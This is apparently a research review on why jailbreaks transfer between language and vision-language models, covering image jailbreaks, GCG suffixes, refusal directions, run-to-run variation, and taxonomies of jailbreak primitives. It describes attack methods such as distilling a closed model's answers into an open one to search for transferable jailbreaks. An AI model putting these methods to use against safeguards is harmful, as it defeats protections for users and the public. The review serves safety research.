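Image jailbreaks seemed to transfer far worse than text jailbreaks. A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as words. An image encoder turns the picture into activations, and a small connecting network converts these into a form the language model can use. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open vision-language models. They searched for images that would make a model answer harmful requests. Every image worked on the model they had searched against but on no other, even one with the same image encoder or language model. When they searched against eight models at once, the image worked on all eight but failed on the rest.

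Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between near-copies. They tested four models that started from identical components and differed only in whether their training included extra data. An image made to jailbreak one of them raised the others' scores for harmful help from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the model it was made for. An image also lost most of its effect on the same model after further training. It had no effect on a model that started from the same components but whose connecting network was first trained separately. Images made using eight close relatives of a target worked almost perfectly on that target, except when the target was the model with the separately trained connecting network.

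Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that an image gives the search too much freedom. There are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000, while the number of possible colour images of 512 by 512 pixels is about 1.9 million digits long. A search can therefore easily find an image that works on one model, or eight, without relying on anything that models in general have in common. The researchers did not rule out the existence of transferable images.

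### Why text might transfer when activations do not

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed a different explanation, which distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations. Two models can respond to every text in the same way while using different internal coordinates. A text attack that works on one will then work on the other, but an attack that adds a vector to one model's activations may have no effect when the same vector is added to the other's.

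Two models can give the same output for every text but respond differently when the same vector is added to their activations. Suppose a model's output is w · h, where h is the activation for a text and w is a fixed list of weights. If we rotate w and every activation by the same angle, we get a second model with exactly the same output for every text. Let w = (1, 0) and the rotation be 90 degrees, so the second model's weights are (0, 1). Adding the vector (1, 0) to the activation raises the first model's output by 1 but doesn't change the second model's output.

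Gupta and colleagues proved a general version for random rotations. With H dimensions, the strongest attack on the first model has an average effect on the second, ignoring its sign, of about

√(2 / πH)

of its original size. For H = 4,096, a common size for a language model, that is about 1.2%. In half of all cases, the effect even goes the wrong way.

Experiments on real models gave similar results. The researchers took eight language models, grouped so that those in each set had activations of equal length, and searched each one for a soft prompt, a series of vectors fed to the model in place of ordinary tokens. The soft prompts could jailbreak the model they were found on but mostly had no effect on the others. Strings of ordinary text did transfer between vision-language models from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had used for most of their image experiments. Gupta and colleagues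 searched for each string on two of these models and tried it on 14 others, without any image in the input. A single string's success rate could range from 0% to 100%, depending on the target model. Transfer seemed somewhat stronger between models built on the same language model, while the image encoder made little difference.

On this account, an image acts more like a soft prompt than like text, because each model's connecting network converts the image into that model's own internal representation. Gupta and colleagues found images that transferred, but only between models whose connecting networks produced similar activations.

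### An image that did transfer

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, produced a single image that jailbroke models from several developers, although they used only one, Qwen2-VL 7B, to search for it. They conclude that earlier images failed to transfer because the searches fitted them too closely to the source model. In one comparison, an image from a less restricted search worked better on the source model (89.8% against 81.6%) but worse on the others (52.0% against 71.8% on average).

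The attack combines the image with text. To measure how much the image contributes, the researchers ran the attack without it on several open models. The table shows the results for AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Target model | No attack | Attack without the image | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
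| GLM-4.1V 9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |

The text alone accounts for nearly all the jailbreak's success on LLaVA. The image clearly matters on the other three models, one of which, GLM, comes from a different developer than the source model.

The evidence from commercial models is weaker. Across small versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3, the attack succeeded 32.3% of the time on average, but the models also gave harmful answers 20.0% of the time with no attack. Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests for this test, which may explain the high starting rate. The gain of 12 percentage points could also come partly from the text.

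This result contradicts the impression that image jailbreaks are specific to each model, but it is compatible with much of Gupta and colleagues' explanation. Cui and colleagues think their image contains patterns that many vision-language models learn to recognise. If so, the models interpret the image in the same way, much as they would interpret a text, and the differences between their internal coordinates matter less.

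### Predicting transfer from similarity

These studies all suggest that transfer depends on how alike two models are. Angell and colleagues tried to measure this using 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from every model. The StrongREJECT judge scored each response from 0 to 1.

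From the ten scores, they calculated two quantities for each prompt and model:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

If two of a jailbreak's ten responses score 0.9 and the other eight score 0, its strength is 0.18 and its success is 0.9. Strength reflects how reliably a jailbreak works, and success reflects the worst answer it produced. The distinction matters because models respond inconsistently. For nearly one in five prompts, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1.

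To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the last token's activation about four fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. They then compared the two lists:

similarity = (neighbours on both lists) / (neighbours on at least one list)

Suppose we list two neighbours for prompt a. If one model's list is {b, c} and the other's is {b, d}, the lists share one prompt out of three, so the similarity is 1/3. To compare whole models, the researchers added up the shared neighbours for all 10,000 prompts and divided by the total number of neighbours on at least one model's list. Unrelated lists would have a similarity of about 0.005. A similarity of 0.5, which few pairs of models exceeded, means that two models share, on average, about 67 of each prompt's 100 neighbours.

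Finally, they measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another. They counted a jailbreak as working if its success was above 0.5, then calculated the probability that a jailbreak that worked on the second model had been stronger on the first model than a jailbreak that failed on the second. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They did this in both directions between the models and averaged the results.

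When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. For dissimilar pairs, the predictions varied in quality and were sometimes just as good. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This pattern supports the idea of shared causes, with some reservations. The measure compares how jailbreaks rank by strength on two models, not how often they transfer. A well-protected model might be vulnerable to only a handful of prompts, and the result would still be close to 1 if those were the strongest prompts on the other model. The rankings may also be similar because some requests are mild and some techniques are effective. Comparing only jailbreaks that use the same technique on similarly harmful requests would help rule this out.

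The 380 pairs also contain only 190 distinct results, from 20 models, because each pair is counted once in each direction and the averaging makes both values the same. Only six of the models have 14 billion parameters or more, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The researchers chose the depth at which they measured similarity because it predicted transfer best, which would tend to make the relationship look stronger.

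### Training one model on another's harmless answers

Angell and colleagues then tried to increase similarity directly through distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks* had proposed a similar test two years earlier, but Angell and colleagues used open models as the teachers.

They collected the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained the student on them once. Such training can weaken a model's refusals, so they mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests. They never asked the teacher anything harmful, so if the student became vulnerable to the same jailbreaks as the teacher, it couldn't have learned this by copying harmful answers.

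They did this with three pairs of models. Qwen 2.5 7B learned from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B learned from the original Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B. Similarity rose the most in the last pair, from 0.28 to 0.42, so the average number of shared neighbours rose from about 44 to 59 out of 100. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within a family hardly changed similarity, perhaps because those models were already so similar.

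The researchers next selected the jailbreaks that were strong on the student and measured their average success on the teacher. This average rose during distillation in all three pairs, whether "strong" meant a strength of at least 0.5 or a stricter cutoff. Strings found by running GCG on the distilled students also worked better on the teachers than strings found on the original students.

This is much better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed one of the models and transfer changed with it. Worryingly, it also means an attacker could collect a closed model's answers to innocent questions, train an open model on them and search for jailbreaks on that model, without sending the closed model any suspicious requests until the attack is ready.

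### Similar representations or similar behaviour?

Angell and colleagues conclude that transferable jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, so the problem is more fundamental than gaps in safety training. The experiments are consistent with this but don't rule out simpler explanations.

The models' common origin could also explain the correlation. Models in the same family tend to share pretraining data, methods and safety training. Any of these could make them fail on the same prompts, and the shared data would make their activations similar too. Angell and colleagues measured similarity only on harmless prompts so that refusals would not affect it directly, but this doesn't remove the influence of a common origin. It would help to look only at pairs from different families, or to give one base model several kinds of safety training and see whether the same jailbreaks still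 work.

Distillation avoids this problem, since the teachers and students came from different families. But it trains the student to behave like the teacher, and similar representations may be a by-product of that. Gupta and colleagues' theory shows that matching behaviour can be enough for jailbreaks to transfer. Suppose a model represents three prompts as a = (0, 0), b = (1, 0) and c = (0, 2), so the nearest neighbour of a is b, and its output is the sum of the two coordinates. A second model triples the first coordinate, which moves b to (3, 0) and makes c the nearest neighbour of a. If the second model also divides the first coordinate by three when it computes the output, it gives the same output as the first model for every text, so every text jailbreak would transfer perfectly despite the different representations. This may be why some pairs of models with dissimilar representations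 had strong transfer in Angell and colleagues' data.

A student can also learn habits that matter for safety from the teacher's harmless answers, such as how the teacher usually opens an answer and how closely it follows instructions about format. Wei and colleagues' jailbreaks relied on such instructions, so a student that learns to follow them as the teacher does might be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

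Some details make it harder to attribute the rise in transfer to more similar representations. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different course. The researchers think the two differed because they measured similarity at only one layer. They also measured it on prompts from the instruction collection they used for training, so similarity may have risen less on other kinds of text. The set of jailbreaks that counted as strong also changed as the student changed. If the student became harder to jailbreak, the remaining strong jailbreaks might be ones that work better on every model.

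Testing a third model could settle part of this. A researcher could train Qwen on Gemma's answers and test whether jailbreaks found on Qwen become more effective on Llama as well as on Gemma. If they improved only on Gemma, Qwen must have learned something specific to Gemma. If they improved equally on both, distillation would only be making Qwen a better model on which to search for jailbreaks.

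Three distillations, each trained once with one set of training choices, are also limited evidence for a general claim. All 20 models are open, text-only transformers released in 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model, so the results may not hold for current commercial systems.

### Transfer that works in only one direction

The similarity between two models can't fully explain transfer, because it is the same in both directions, while jailbreaks often transfer better in one direction than the other. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Strings found on Llama often worked on Qwen, but those found on Qwen hardly ever worked on Llama, which was harder to jailbreak.

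Shared causes could produce this pattern if the models differ in how much it takes to overcome their refusals. Suppose each string weakens refusal equally in both models, and that Llama stops refusing at 5 units and Qwen at 3. A string that works on Llama must reach at least 5, so it also works on Qwen. A search on Qwen can stop at 3, and most of the strings it finds will be too weak for Llama. This would also explain why strength on the source model matters in Angell and colleagues' results.

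Ball, Hasrati and colleagues looked for what successful strings have in common by measuring how far each one moves the activation away from refusal. They call this the suffix push:

push = (a · r) − (a′ · r)

Here r is the refusal direction, a is the activation for the request alone and a′ is the activation with the string added. They also measured how far the string moved the activation at right angles to r, and how strongly the original request's activation pointed along r. For each of four models, they generated 10,000 strings, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried the strings on requests other than the ones they were made for.

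Within each model, strings with a larger push tended to succeed more often. In Qwen, raising the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21, with the other measures at their average values. For strings transferred from Llama to Qwen, the same increase multiplied the odds by about 4. For strings transferred from Qwen to Llama, there were too few successes to find any significant relationship. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a poor predictor of whether a string made for one would work on the other.

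These results fit those of Yu and colleagues, who found that GCG and three other attacks all shift activations away from refusal. These results also connect that shift with transfer between models, but the evidence is limited to one pair of small models, and transfer succeeded in only one direction. They don't explain why a string tuned on Llama should push Qwen's activations the same way. The researchers also tested cause and effect within models by rewording requests to point more strongly along the refusal direction. Strings then succeeded less often, but the effect was weak, with correlations of −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2.

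Vision-language models show some of the same lopsidedness. Cui and colleagues found that transfer generally improved with a larger source model or a smaller target. It was weakest when the source was LLaVA, which answered 80% of one set of harmful requests without an attack. Such a model refuses little, so an attack found on it need not be strong enough to work on a better-protected one.

If jailbreaks made for strong models usually work on weaker ones, a small model could be used to detect them. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving about 30,000 jailbreak prompts made for three larger models to six small ones with between 125 million and about a billion parameters. The rate of transfer varied, but the small models gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts often enough to distinguish those prompts from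 harmless ones. A filter given these draft answers along with the prompt missed 32.4% fewer jailbreaks from GCG and AutoDAN on average, although the improvement varied widely.

This can flag harmful prompts even if the small models don't share the large models' weaknesses. One of the six, OPT-125M, has had no safety training, so an unsafe answer from it may show only that the prompt asks for something harmful.

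## Models trained alike that fail on different prompts

Models from different developers differ in data, architecture and safety training, so when a jailbreak works on one model but not another, it's hard to say which difference is responsible. The cause might also be chance. Pretraining starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same data end with different ones. If those random differences determine which jailbreaks work, even models trained the same way will fail on different prompts.

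*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with base models from DataDecide, a public collection that covers 25 data recipes. A recipe is a body of training text built with particular choices about sources, filtering and mixing. DataDecide has three pretraining runs for each recipe, which differ only in their seed, the number that sets the model's random starting parameters and the order of the training text. Each model has a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

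The researchers gave each of the 75 base models the same post-training twice, with the same safety examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automated judge, WildGuard, labeled the refusals. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that are not refusals, and its vulnerability profile is the list of these shares for all the prompts.

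The researchers compared profiles by their correlation, which is 1 if two profiles rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Correlation measures whether the same prompts tend to work on both models, not how many prompts work on each. If one model fails 10 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their profiles still correlate at 1.

### Correcting for sampling noise

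Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. A model that fails half the time on a prompt will often fail 8 or 12 times out of 20, so even two identical models would have slightly different measured profiles. Without a correction, this noise would look like a difference between models.

Chang and colleagues first estimated each profile's reliability, the correlation one would expect if they measured the same model again in the same way. They split the 20 answers into two sets of 10 and correlated the two resulting profiles. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full profile is 2h / (1 + h), which is higher than h because 20 answers are less noisy than 10. For example, if h is 0.90, the reliability is about 0.95. They then divided the observed correlation between two models by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

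corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose two profiles have an observed correlation of 0.75 and reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.90. The corrected correlation is 0.75 / √(0.95 × 0.90), or about 0.81. The correction accounts for random variation between answers, but not for mistakes the judge makes every time.

### How much the models have in common

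| What two models share, besides architecture and safety training | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The pretraining run and its data | 0.984 |
| The data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The order was the same for all 25 recipes. A new run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data lowered it by only another 0.032. The researchers had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

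The paper's title emphasises the differences, but 0.779 is a high correlation for models that share neither a run nor a data recipe. The three averages can show how much of a profile is common to all the models. Suppose a profile is the sum of four independent parts: c, which is the same in every model; d, which depends on the data; r, which depends on the run; and p, which depends on the order of the post-training examples. Suppose also that each part varies equally across prompts in every model, and that the variances add up to 1. Two models with different data share only c, so their correlation equals the variance of c. Models with the same data share c and d, and models from the same run share c, d and r. Subtraction gives the rest:

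| Part of the profile | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all 150 models | 0.779 | about 78% |
| Data | 0.811 − 0.779 | about 3% |
| Pretraining run | 0.984 − 0.811 | about 17% |
| Order of post-training examples | 1 − 0.984 | about 2% |

Chang and colleagues don't publish this breakdown, and its accuracy depends on its assumptions. Their related calculation for models with the same data, which omits the noise correction, attributes 16.2% of the variance to the run, 1.5% to post-training order and 6.4% to sampling. With sampling noise excluded, the run and post-training order account for 17% and 2% of the remaining variance, the same as in this breakdown.

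Most of what decides whether a prompt works was thus common to all these models. This common part includes what makes a prompt strong or weak in general, such as how harmful the request is, and the effects of the shared architecture and safety training. It should be smaller among models that have less of their architecture and training in common. OLMo 2 1B had almost the same post-training but was pretrained separately, and its profile had an average correlation of only 0.636 with those of the 150 models.

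The correlation depends heavily on the safety data. In a further experiment, the researchers took the three base models of their main recipe and replaced all 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public collections. Two models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data had a correlation of 0.558, well below the 0.814 between different runs of this recipe with the same safety data. When both the run and the safety data differed, the correlation was 0.470.

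Nearly all of this drop came from prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that had also supplied much of the original safety data. On those prompts, models from the same run but with different safety data had a correlation of 0.390, compared with 0.821 on jailbreaks from HarmBench. The coverage explanation of Wei and colleagues would predict this, because the new safety data no longer included examples from WildJailbreak. The drop also limits the main result, because although the run matters more than the pretraining data when safety training is fixed, a change of safety data can matter more than either. Among models trained on the new safety data, the gap in correlation between same-run and different-run pairs was 0.178, about as large as before.

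The small share for pretraining data also depends on which recipes are compared. Many of the 25 recipes use the same few collections of web text with different filters or mixtures. One unusual recipe kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated highest. Models trained with it had an average correlation of 0.647 with models trained on other data and 0.794 with models from other runs of the same recipe. For this recipe, the data had nearly as large an effect as the run.

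Data also seems to matter more than the run or post-training order for how often a model fails. When the researchers compared the models' average vulnerability, they attributed 49% of the variance to the data recipe, 32% to the run and 19% to post-training order. These estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data. With a second judge, Qwen3Guard, the estimates were 23% for the data and 49% for the run.

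### The best attack on one run is seldom the best on another

Some of the prompts came from HarmBench's collection of human-written jailbreaks, which combines 91 templates with 300 harmful requests. For each model, Chang and colleagues found the template with the highest average success. The same template was best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

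These percentages could exaggerate the difference, because the best of 91 templates may be only slightly ahead of the second best. Each template has just 5 to 24 prompts, which partly explains why even models from the same run disagree a third of the time. But large leads also reversed more often between runs than within one. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on a model from the same run and 25.3% of the time on a model from a different run. For leads of more than 20 points, the order reversed 0.05% of the time within a run and 8.9% of the time between runs.

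The researchers then removed the average effects of templates and requests. Suppose a model fails on half of all prompts, a template raises that rate by 20 percentage points and a request lowers it by 10. The expected failure rate for that template with that request is 60%. If the actual rate is 90%, the remaining 30 points are specific to that combination. With the average effects removed, the correlation was 0.946 for pairs from the same run, 0.421 for pairs from different runs on the same data and 0.365 for pairs from different data. The gap in correlation between the first two groups grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

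In the same breakdown of these figures, the training run accounts for about 53% of the variance and the part common to the models for about 37%. The models are therefore fairly similar in which templates are strong and which requests are easy, but much less similar in which template works with which request.

Most of the differences are in how often a prompt makes a model fail, rather than whether it ever does. The researchers called a prompt reliable if a model failed on it at least nine times in ten. Their figures imply that about 22% of prompts were reliable on a typical model. A prompt that was reliable on one model was also reliable on another model from the same run 75.0% of the time, on a model from another run 60.9% of the time, and on a model trained on different data 58.7% of the time. So a prompt that is reliable on a model from one run is almost three times as likely as an average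 prompt to be reliable on a model from another. Only 0.2% of comparisons between runs on the same data involved a prompt that was reliable on one model and worked at most one time in ten on the other.

In another comparison, the 10% of prompts that were most effective against each model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. An attacker could therefore expect a strong jailbreak found on one run to remain useful on another, though it might no longer be the best one.

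The differences are mostly small, but they are consistent enough to identify which run a model came from. The researchers took one model's profile from each of the 75 runs and looked for the most similar profile among a second set of 75 models, also one from each run. The closest match came from the same run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. They also tried to identify the data recipe of runs they had not used as references, and succeeded in 24 of 50 cases, compared with the 2 that guessing would get right on average.

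### Repeating a run with the same seed

In a test by Chang and colleagues, reusing a model's seed only partly reproduced its weaknesses. They pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, with identical starting parameters and text in the same order. The three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds on the same data and 0.985 for models from the same run. Using the same seed therefore closed only about a sixth of the gap between runs with different seeds and models from the same run.

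In a separate check, runs with identical settings had slightly different parameters after the first training step. Graphics processors do many additions at once, in an order that can vary. Since computers round the results, a different order can change the last digits. The researchers think part of the attention calculation may be responsible, though they did not isolate it. Training magnifies such differences. By the end, the distance between the parameters of the original run and those of its first repeat was 94% of the distance between the original and a run with a different seed.

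They also trained two models that each took their starting parameters from one earlier run and their text order from another. The correlation between profiles was 0.822 when runs shared only the starting parameters or only the text order, and 0.823 when they shared neither. With so few runs, a small effect is still possible. But most of the variation in the profile between runs evidently comes from tiny accidents that no developer chose, rather than from the text order or starting parameters. So no fault in the training method explains why one run is weak against a particular pairing and another is not.

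### The refusal direction in different runs

Models trained alike could differ by chance in how they refuse, or they could share much the same mechanism and differ in which prompts trigger it. An appendix to the paper examines this in 12 models from the main recipe, made from three pretraining runs with four post-training orders each. The researchers computed a refusal direction for each model, much as Arditi and colleagues had. The models didn't refuse 22% to 30% of plain harmful requests before the researchers removed this direction, and 80% to 98% afterward.

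At a fixed layer and token, directions from the same run had an average cosine of 0.947. Directions from different runs were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.021, as expected when each run has its own coordinates. Removing another run's direction from a model had almost no effect until the researchers rotated it to match that model's activations. Removing the rotated direction was on average 90% as effective as removing the model's own, compared with 4% when the rotation was fitted to mismatched prompts.

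This repeats Bosco and Srinivasan's result for models that differ only in their pretraining run, and leaves the same doubt about whether a fitted rotation finds a shared mechanism. For one of the runs, the match also depended on chat-format tokens that are identical in every prompt. Without them, the cosine between the rotated direction and the receiving model's own direction fell from at least 0.92 to at most 0.30, so Chang and colleagues do not claim that the two directions are the same.

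A second experiment is more informative about why the profiles differ. The researchers measured how far each jailbreak prompt's activation extended along the model's refusal direction, at the last token in a late layer. They then changed that one number for each prompt to match its value in a model from another run, after allowing for differences in average and spread. They left the direction itself alone. To measure the effect, they calculated

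closure = (correlation after − correlation before) / (same-run correlation − correlation before)

where the correlations before and after are with the model that supplied the values. If the change raises this correlation from 0.82 to 0.90, and models from the same run correlate at 0.984, the closure is 0.08 / 0.164, or about 0.49. Over 12 pairs, the average was in fact 0.492. When the researchers assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the two profiles became less alike. Making the change at an earlier layer and a different token closed only about 3% of the gap.

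Changing how strongly each prompt triggers the refusal signal reproduces about half of the difference between runs, and the other half remains unexplained. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages, where a shared mechanism worked but some requests failed to trigger it. The refusal signal was measured late in the model's processing, so the result can't show why a prompt triggers a stronger signal in one run than in another.

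### Small models and an inaccurate judge

The largest models in the study have a billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial systems have. The researchers predicted that the gap between same-run and different-run pairs would shrink steadily as models got larger, but it was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. When they counted only harmful answers instead of all non-refusals, the gap grew from 0.064 to 0.165. These figures are little help in predicting what happens in much larger models. Larger tests would be expensive, since each run must repeat all of pretraining.

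All 150 models also come from one family, with the same architecture and post-training method. The researchers left out the reinforcement learning stages that followed preference optimisation in OLMo 2. Those stages add no safety data, but many commercial models receive extensive reinforcement learning, and the study can't show whether this training makes different runs more alike.

The judge, WildGuard, often mistakes refusals for compliance. Average vulnerability was 52.8% by its labels and 27.8% after a correction based on human labels. Models from the same run tend to write nearly identical answers, so WildGuard may make the same mistakes on all of them, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

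To check whether the judge had created this effect, two of the authors labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote each one or how the judge had labelled it. Without the noise correction, the correlation was higher for pairs from the same run than for pairs from different runs, by 0.156 with the human labels (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) and by 0.203 with the judge's labels on the same answers. The judge therefore did not create the effect, but it may have exaggerated it.

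### Comparing maps of failure

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared three models that differ in far more than their training run: Meta's open Llama 3 8B, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B and OpenAI's commercial GPT-5-Mini. They classified prompts by how indirect the request is and how much authority the speaker claims, and divided each feature into 25 levels to make a grid of 625 cells. A search program altered prompts over 15,000 steps and kept the prompt in each cell that got the most harmful answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and each answer's overall score was its highest category score.

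| Model | Cells the search filled | Cells with a score above 0.5 | Share of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% |

These counts agree with the percentages in the paper, but another count cannot be right. On Llama, the token-search attack GCG filled 7.2% of the grid, which is 45 cells, yet the paper reports 173 cells above 0.5 for it. The text also describes GPT-5-Mini's total score as the lowest, but GPT-OSS has a lower one in the table.

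The models differ greatly in how many kinds of prompt work against them, but we can't tell from the totals whether the same kinds work against each. Llama's 370 vulnerable cells and GPT-OSS's 146 could have anywhere from 0 to 146 in common. If GPT-OSS's cells were scattered at random over the grid, about 86 would coincide with Llama's. GPT-5-Mini has no vulnerable cells, so it has no overlap with either model.

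Empty cells aren't necessarily safe either. On GPT-OSS, a different attack, PAIR, filled 395 cells, while the main search filled 227. Since the search keeps a different prompt for each model, two models can be vulnerable in the same cell without failing on any of the same prompts. A shared cell would be evidence that both models are weak to a style of prompt, which is a much looser overlap than the one Chang and colleagues measured.

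The scores for GPT-5-Mini are also odd, because every method tried on it, including random prompts, reached a maximum of exactly 0.50. The judges may have given many refusals a score of about a half, in which case the average of 0.47 would be weak evidence of harm. In all three models, scores changed abruptly at certain levels of claimed authority. Munshi and colleagues take this as a sign that models recognise authority in steps, but a language model that tends to give certain round numbers when rating prompts could also produce this pattern.

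Even an exact comparison of the maps would not show how much of the difference comes from the developers' choices. The results from the 150 small models suggest that two pretraining runs of the same model would produce somewhat different maps. The difference between those two maps would be the baseline for comparing models from different developers.

### Predicting how vulnerable a model is

If models have much in common, researchers should be able to predict a new model's vulnerability from that of similar models. Helm, Liu and Yang did this for 79 models from 24 providers in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026). Unlike Angell and colleagues, who compared activations, they needed only the models' answers, so the method also works on closed models.

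They gave every model the same prompts and converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The distance between two models is

D = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₘ²) / m]

where m is the number of prompts and eⱼ is the distance between the two models' average answer vectors for prompt j. The researchers used these distances to place the models on a map with eight dimensions, and predicted a new model's attack success rate from those of the models around it.

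One test was whether the map could identify the most vulnerable quarter of models, scored so that a perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets about 0.25. With five prompts, the map scored 0.67, while counting how many of the five prompts worked scored 0.59. Combining the map with the count scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with 50. At 50 prompts, however, the count received 84% of the weight on average and did almost as well by itself. Similarity to other models is therefore most useful when there are very few test results.

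A map made from harmless prompts was about as useful as one made from a typical category of harmful prompts, which suggests that the map captures a general tendency to comply or refuse. Helm and colleagues were predicting an average over 2,622 attacks, so they didn't need to know which ones would work. In the small-model study, 12 models trained on the same data had similar average vulnerabilities, between 46% and 51% according to the judge, even though the profiles of different runs correlated at only about 0.81. It is therefore possible to predict a model's overall vulnerability well and still be wrong about many individual prompts.

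That overall tendency doesn't depend only on training. The researchers gave a single model, Gemma 3 4B, 100 different system prompts. All 100 configurations had the same parameters, and so the same pretraining, but their attack success rates ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. The map also helped identify the most vulnerable configurations.

They also tested whether similar models benefit from the same defence, an example of an attack and a refusal placed before the user's prompt. For each of 23 models, they chose the example that worked best and tried it on other models. When they judged responses by searching for refusal phrases, an example chosen for the nearest model on the map reduced attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for one chosen for a model from the same provider. When they used a language model as the judge, the difference was much smaller, with reductions of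 22.1 and 21.2 points.

The examples may have helped similar models mostly by making them more likely to refuse any request, rather than by repairing weaknesses the models share. By the phrase-matching judge, the share of harmless requests the models answered fell from 73% to 41%. On attacks that the researchers had not used to choose the examples, the drop in harmful answers was about as large as the drop in answers to harmless requests.

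## Universal jailbreaks on deployed models, and the techniques they combine

Chang and colleagues trained their own models, so they could compare models trained alike. Outsiders can't control how commercial models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok are trained, but they can test the same jailbreaks on all of them. Researchers did this in 2026, using jailbreaks built mostly from techniques that were already public.

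### How many techniques are there?

Many new jailbreaks resemble older ones. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) classifies jailbreaks that consist of a single text prompt. Its four families divide into eight categories and then seventeen mechanisms, and each jailbreak is listed under only its dominant mechanism.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) list 67 jailbreak techniques in *AI Security Leaderboard*, written for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They call each technique a primitive because attackers usually combine several. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 support it, 17 change its form (for example by encoding the text) and 6 are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer.

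The two counts differ mainly because MLCommons gives a jailbreak made of four primitives a single label, while Timm and colleagues break it into its four parts. They also include follow-up messages and images, which the MLCommons classification leaves out.

Even a short list of parts allows a huge number of jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker picks one primitive to carry the request, any selection of the 21 supporting ones, at most one change of form and at most one follow-up. The number of possible combinations is

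23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6 billion

Many of these are invalid, because some primitives don't fit together, but Timm and colleagues still count more than 100 million valid ones.

Other researchers classify jailbreak techniques differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups them into seven families. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) sorts 17 attacks into six categories, largely by how the attacker produces the prompt, so a prompt written by hand and a similar one written by a program can fall into different categories. The number of techniques therefore depends partly on who classifies them and for what purpose.

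*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) treats new attacks as recombinations of old skills. There are millions of possible combinations, so researchers can easily find one that resembles a new attack after the fact. The idea is therefore informative only if they fix the list of skills before the attack appears. Even then, new attacks might reuse old skills simply because attackers copy one another. Timm and colleagues took most of their primitives from papers, code repositories and online forums.

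### Why a list of techniques is not a list of causes

Techniques and causes don't match one to one. In tests by Chen and colleagues, multiple-choice questions apparently exploited different weaknesses in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Conversely, experiments by Ball and colleagues suggest that nonsense strings and role play may exploit the same weakness.

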